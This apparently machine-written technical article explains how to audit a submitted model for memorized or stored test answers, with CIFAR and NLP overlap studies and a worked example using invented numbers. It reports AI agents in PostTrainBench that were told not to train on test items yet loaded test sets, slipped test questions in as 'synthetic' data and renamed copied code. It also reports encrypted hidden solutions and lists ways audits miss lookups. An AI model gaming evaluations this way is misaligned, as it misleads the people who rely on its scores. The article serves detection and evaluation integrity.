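Another of Nguyen's experiments suggests that memorization can make a model worse at using short contexts. He trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on the same stories ten times, until its predictions for new stories began to get worse. Its predictions from only the last two to seven tokens also got worse, even on the training stories. Nguyen suggests that the model was using its capacity to memorize long contexts instead of learning what usually follows a short phrase. If so, a model memorizing its training text may agree less with the simple counting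 rules as training continues.

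## Auditing a single submitted model

Suppose a competition organizer must decide whether a submitted image classifier is a lookup table. The developer may have reasons to hide how the model works, and a model that stores answers can pass one check and fail another. The audit therefore has several parts, starting with finding out what the auditor can obtain.

### What the auditor has to work with

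| Available | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Predictions on request | Testing the model on official, fresh and slightly altered inputs |
| Training data | Finding each input's nearest training example, and training control learners |
| Test data with answers | Searching the training data and the submitted files for test items |
| Code | Looking for stored answers, and retraining the model with some labels altered |
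| Weights | Measuring distance in the model's own features |

An organizer can require much of this in advance. In Parameter Golf, a 2026 competition run by OpenAI, entrants trained small language models and submitted their code and weights in at most 16 MB. The rules, set out in *What exactly counts toward the 16MB artifact size?*, also required logs from several training runs and banned network access during scoring. Without that ban, an entrant could have kept a table of answers on another computer.

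A size limit alone rules out only the largest tables. The 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 take up 154 MB as raw pixels, but storing a 64-byte embedding of each image instead would reduce this to 3.2 MB. A table that only identifies the 10,000 official test images needs even less space, about 4 kB for the answers and 40 kB for a four-byte fingerprint of each image.

If the code is available, reading it may settle the question. Auditors increasingly use language models to read code and logs, but these models make mistakes. The US standards agency NIST had people confirm every case of successful cheating that its tool found in records of AI agents, but warns that the tool may have missed others. An auditor can first test the language model on known cases, such as the 1,000 labelled records that the evaluation platform Harbor hosts for this purpose. Only 154 are clean, so the set is better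 for measuring missed cases than rare false alarms.

### Searching for stored test answers

The auditor should search separately for memorized training answers and stored test answers. The developer was allowed to use the training data, but stored test answers are a different fault because they raise the score only on the official test.

In *SOTA Attempt*, spokane-way (2026) openly submitted a language model to the Parameter Golf contest with 8.75 MB of stored data from the validation text that OpenAI used to score entries. The score was the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of that text, so lower was better. This entry scored 1.02, compared with 1.22 for OpenAI's simple baseline. The organizer refused to count it as a record and called it equivalent to training on the validation set. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* adds that other entrants' coding agents sometimes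 copied ideas from rule-breaking entries that scored unusually well.

Concealed solutions are harder to detect. Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update* describes a submission to its benchmark of command-line tasks in which the agent's program file contained encrypted solutions. Searching that file for the text of the solutions would have found nothing. The organizers removed the entry, and the company behind it apologized.

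AI agents that build models can also put test answers into them. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents ten hours on one graphics processor to improve a small language model's score on a benchmark, and told them not to train on the test items. An automated audit of the code and training data raised 23 contamination flags across five agents. Some agents had loaded the test set directly, and others had written test questions into their scripts as "synthetic" examples. One agent renamed the functions in copied programming problems but kept the logic. The agent with the best overall score, which used Claude Opus 4.6, received 12 flags in 84 runs. The flags identify contaminated training data but don't measure how much of it each model could recall.

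To check whether a model learned from the official test items, the auditor can build a second nearest-neighbour baseline that stores those items instead of the training examples. New inputs are informative when their closest test item and closest training example have different answers. If the model gives the test item's answer on these inputs more often than control learners do, it has probably learned from the test set.

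Errors in the official answers are even more useful. If 50 official answers are wrong, control learners will match a few of them by making the same mistakes, while a model that stored the answer key will reproduce most of them. An organizer could plant errors in the copy of the answers that entrants might find and use a correct copy for scoring.

### Overlap that nobody intended

A test set can contain near-duplicates of training examples even if nobody cheated. Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do we train on test data?*, looked for them in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They trained a small network on the training images, used its features to find the closest training image to each test image, and inspected the pairs by eye in order of distance. They stopped after 20 unrelated pairs in a row.

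"Do We Train on Test Data?" reports that 286 of the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10 and 891 of the 10,000 in CIFAR-100 had a duplicate in the training set. Its overall figures of 3.3% and 10% also include 39 and 104 duplicates within the test sets. Most duplicates were the same photograph with changes in colour, position or scale. CIFAR-10 had no exact duplicates, so a search for identical images would have found no overlap there.

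ResNet-110, a standard network, misclassified none of the duplicated CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 5.3% of the whole test set. On CIFAR-100, it misclassified 2.9% of the duplicates and 26.1% of the whole test set. Almost any trained model will give the neighbour's answer on these images, so they raise the agreement rate without helping to identify a lookup table. The auditor should report them separately.

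Barz and Denzler then replaced the duplicates with new pictures from the same source. ResNet-110's error rose from 5.26% to 5.77% on CIFAR-10 and from 26.05% to 29.24% on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-10 increase is 51 extra errors, which must all be on the 325 replacement images, so the network got at least 16% of the replacements wrong. That is about three times its usual error rate, so the new images were probably harder than average, and losing memorized answers explains only part of the increase. The six networks they tested kept the same ranking on CIFAR-100, and only two swapped places on CIFAR-10. Overlap distorted the absolute scores much more than the comparison between models, which is a good reason to judge a submission against control learners trained on the same duplicates.

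Overlap doesn't always matter, even for absolute scores. *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019) reports that removing near-duplicates from several image test sets barely changed the results. The duplicates were in the pretraining data, which the model saw before it was trained on each test's task, so it may have seen the images without the test's answers.

The amount of overlap also depends heavily on the definition. *Out-distribution aware Self-training in an Open World Setting* (2020) describes a search of Tiny Images, the 80 million web pictures from which both CIFAR sets came. By another group's definition, Tiny Images contained nearly 14 million near-duplicates of 10,000 test images. The paper's search removed about 24,000 for CIFAR-10 and 60,000 for CIFAR-100. It used pixel distance first, then checked less certain candidates with two measures of visual similarity.

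### Using at least two distances

Kambhatla, Nguyen and Choi (2023), in *Quantifying Train-Evaluation Overlap with Nearest Neighbors*, show how much an audit's result can depend on the choice of distance. They studied eleven English-language datasets, nine of which involve choosing a label, and reported lookup results for eight of those nine. For each test item, they copied the label of the closest training example, measuring distance with either SimCSE, a general sentence embedding, or features from RoBERTa-large, a language model they had trained on the task. The table compares the accuracy of both lookups with that of the trained model.

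| Task | Random guess | Lookup, general embedding | Lookup, task features | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News: topic of a news article | 25.7% | 89.8% | 93.8% | 95.5% |
| IMDb: verdict of a film review | 50.2% | 72.8% | 94.8% | 95.2% |
| MNLI: whether one sentence implies another | 33.2% | 45.9% | 89.1% | 89.9% |
| WinoGrande: which name fits a gap | 49.6% | 51.8% | 49.8% | 78.4% |

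With the task features, the lookup came within four points of the trained model on seven of the eight datasets. This comparison is nearly circular, as it is with image classifiers. On MNLI, the neighbours this lookup found shared an average of 12% of their words with the test item, compared with 34% for neighbours found with the general embedding.

The general embedding gives a very different result for the same model. IMDb has only two labels, so the model's prediction and the neighbour's label agree whenever both are wrong. Based on the accuracies that Kambhatla and colleagues report, RoBERTa-large gave the neighbour's label on about 73% of the reviews, although it was right on 95%. A lookup table using this embedding would have given the neighbour's label on every review.

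An auditor should use one distance that compares surface detail, such as pixels or shared words, and one from an embedding unrelated to the submitted model. Distance in the model's own features can be a third, as long as the auditor also measures each control learner in its own features. If the submitted model stands out on only one distance, the auditor should report that rather than average the results.

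### Control learners and neighbours that mislead

The control learners should match the submission as described earlier, including the duplicates and wrong labels in their training data. The auditor should also run the whole audit on a real lookup table. If the audit doesn't detect retrieval in the table, a clean result for the submission is little evidence against retrieval.

An audit needs to report agreement by distance to the neighbour, because a model that learned a rule should agree with the neighbour less often as the neighbour becomes less relevant. Kambhatla and colleagues sorted test items by their average similarity to the five closest training examples. They also separated items whose nearest neighbour had the correct label from those whose nearest neighbour did not. On AG News, RoBERTa-large was right 98.4% of the time when the neighbour's label was correct and 69.5% when it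 wasn't. On WinoGrande, the neighbour's label made almost no difference.

When the nearest training example's label was wrong for the test item, greater similarity sometimes lowered accuracy. On ANLI, a dataset of deliberately tricky statements about short passages, accuracy on such items was 60.3% for the least similar 30% and 49.2% for the most similar 30%. Kambhatla and colleagues suggest that the model generalizes too much from the nearest example. The most similar items may also be harder. ANLI often pairs one passage with several statements, and test items shared an average of 95% of their words with their nearest neighbours, so the correct answer could depend on a few words. On three of the eight datasets, including IMDb, accuracy was higher for the most similar items.

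Naturally occurring mismatches have another weakness. Kambhatla and colleagues inspected 100 of them and found that in most, one of the two labels was ambiguous or wrong. For example, two nearly identical reports that Intel had doubled its dividend were labelled "Business" in one set and "Sci/Tech" in the other. If a model gives the neighbour's label in such a case, it may just be because that label is more sensible.

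Deliberately altering labels avoids this problem. An organizer who distributes the training data can secretly change some labels beforehand, choosing examples surrounded by many others with the same correct label. An auditor who has the training code can make the changes and retrain the model. If neither is possible, the auditor has to use existing mismatches and check by hand that the labels are clear.

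The auditor then tests the model on new inputs whose nearest training example, by both distances, has an altered label. The auditor counts how often the model gives that altered label.

### Fresh and slightly altered inputs

A small table of test answers may barely raise a model's score. Suppose a model is right on 88% of 10,000 official test images, and its developer adds a table of the correct answers to 1,000 of them. The table corrects about 120 errors and raises the score to 89.2%. Comparing that score with the model's accuracy on 2,000 fresh images wouldn't reveal the table, because the fresh result has a standard error of about 0.7 points.

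Testing the same images twice is far more sensitive. If the auditor shifts every official image by one pixel, a table that recognizes only exact images no longer matches any of them, and about 120 answers change from right to wrong. Even without a table, the shift would change some of a model's answers. If it would normally change 100 in each direction, the auditor would see about 220 changes from right to wrong and 100 from wrong to right. The difference of 120 is more than six times its standard error.

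The auditor should draw fresh inputs from the same source as the official test and run the control learners on them too. Kambhatla and colleagues tested a lookup that copied labels from a training set of film-review sentences. It was right on 78.9% of new sentences from the same source, 69.9% of full IMDb reviews and 45.0% of tweets. A learner's accuracy may also fall on unfamiliar material, so a drop doesn't prove that the submitted model was using a table.

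### A worked audit

All the numbers in this example are invented. An organizer secretly changes the labels of 200 images in a training set of 50,000, which covers ten categories, and then distributes the set. After receiving a submission, the organizer trains five control learners on the same data until they fit nearly all of its labels. The submission classifies 88% of 2,000 new images correctly, and the controls average 91%.

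The organizer sorts the 2,000 images by distance to the nearest training image. From a larger pool, the organizer selects 50 more images whose nearest training image has an altered label. The table shows how often each model gave the nearest training image's label.

| Images | Submission | Average of controls | Range of controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 2,000 | 89.3% | 82.5% | 81.8–83.3% |
| Nearest 500 | 97% | 95% | 94–96% |
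| Middle 1,000 | 91% | 85% | 84–86% |
| Farthest 500 | 78% | 65% | 63–67% |
| 50 with altered neighbours | 22 of 50 (44%) | 2.4 of 50 (4.8%) | 1–4 of 50 |

The submission is less accurate than the controls, which would normally lower its agreement, so accuracy can't explain the gap. The gap is only two points (about two standard errors) among the nearest 500 images, but 13 points (about six standard errors) among the farthest 500.

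If the submission copies its neighbour on a random share c of images and otherwise behaves like a control with agreement rate a, its agreement rate will be

c + (1 − c)a

Solving for c gives 40%, 40% and 37% for the three distance bands and 41% for the images with altered neighbours. The similar results suggest partial copying throughout the data. A complete lookup table using either distance would have repeated all 50 altered labels.

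The submission has the highest agreement of the six models, but this ranking alone is weak evidence. If all six were ordinary networks, the submission would still come first one time in six. The binomial distribution makes better use of the 50 altered-neighbour images. If a model repeats each altered label with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of at least 22 repeats is

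Σ C(50, x) pˣ (1 − p)⁵⁰⁻ˣ, summed from x = 22 to 50

where C(50, x) is the number of ways to choose x images from 50. The controls repeated 12 of 250 altered labels, or about 5%. To allow for error in that estimate, the organizer sets p to 10%, and the probability is still only about one in two billion.

Chance is therefore not a serious explanation, but an unusual network design might be. Nakkiran and Bansal found that networks that fit every training label can reproduce wrong labels on new data. Some designs may do so over a wider area around each altered example than others. If the submission's code is available, the organizer should use it to retrain the design and add the retrained model to the controls. When the organizer shifts the official test images by one pixel, the submitted model's answers change from right to wrong no more often than the controls' answers do, so nothing suggests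 that the model uses an exact table of test answers.

Fewer altered-neighbour images would have been enough to distinguish a 5% repeat rate from a 50% one. With 17 images, a rule that flags any model with at least four repeats has a 0.9% chance of flagging an ordinary model and a 0.6% chance of missing one that repeats half the altered labels. Detecting weaker copying requires many more images. With 50 images, the threshold must be eight repeats to keep false alarms below 1%, and the rule would then miss about half of models that repeat 15% of the altered labels. Reducing both error rates to 1% for such models would take nearly 200 images.

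### What the audit can miss

A table keyed to exact test inputs has no effect on fresh images or on the altered training labels. The auditor can find it by running the model on the official test items and on slightly altered copies, but only if the auditor has those items. If the table still matches images after small edits, such as a one-pixel shift, the auditor would need stronger edits, which would also change more of an ordinary model's answers.

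The submission may also retrieve by an embedding that the auditor didn't try. The nearest neighbour it finds would then often be a different training example with an ordinary label, so the model would pass the altered-label check. Testing on lightly cropped copies of the altered examples reduces this risk, because almost any sensible distance would match each copy to its original. But ordinary networks that fit all their training labels may also repeat the altered labels on these copies, which would make the submission harder to distinguish from the controls.

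A lookup that takes a vote among 13 neighbours will almost never return a label that was altered on only one of them. If the model reports probabilities, the alteration may still be detectable, because one vote in 13 adds about 8 percentage points to the altered label's probability. The auditor could compare the average increase with that of the controls. If the model reports only its final answer, altering most of the labels in a neighbourhood would change the vote, but it would also change what a genuine learner should predict.

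If the developer withholds the training data, the auditor can't identify neighbours or train matching controls. A public collection can stand in for the missing data, as web text did for commercial chatbots, but a low agreement rate is then weak evidence against retrieval because the relevant examples may not be in the collection. The developer might also supply only part of the data, and the audit would then look complete but miss the undeclared examples. The best check for undeclared data is to retrain the model from the declared code and data, since a model that relied on other examples should do worse when rebuilt without them. In Parameter Golf, OpenAI independently reproduced every entry on its leaderboard of records.
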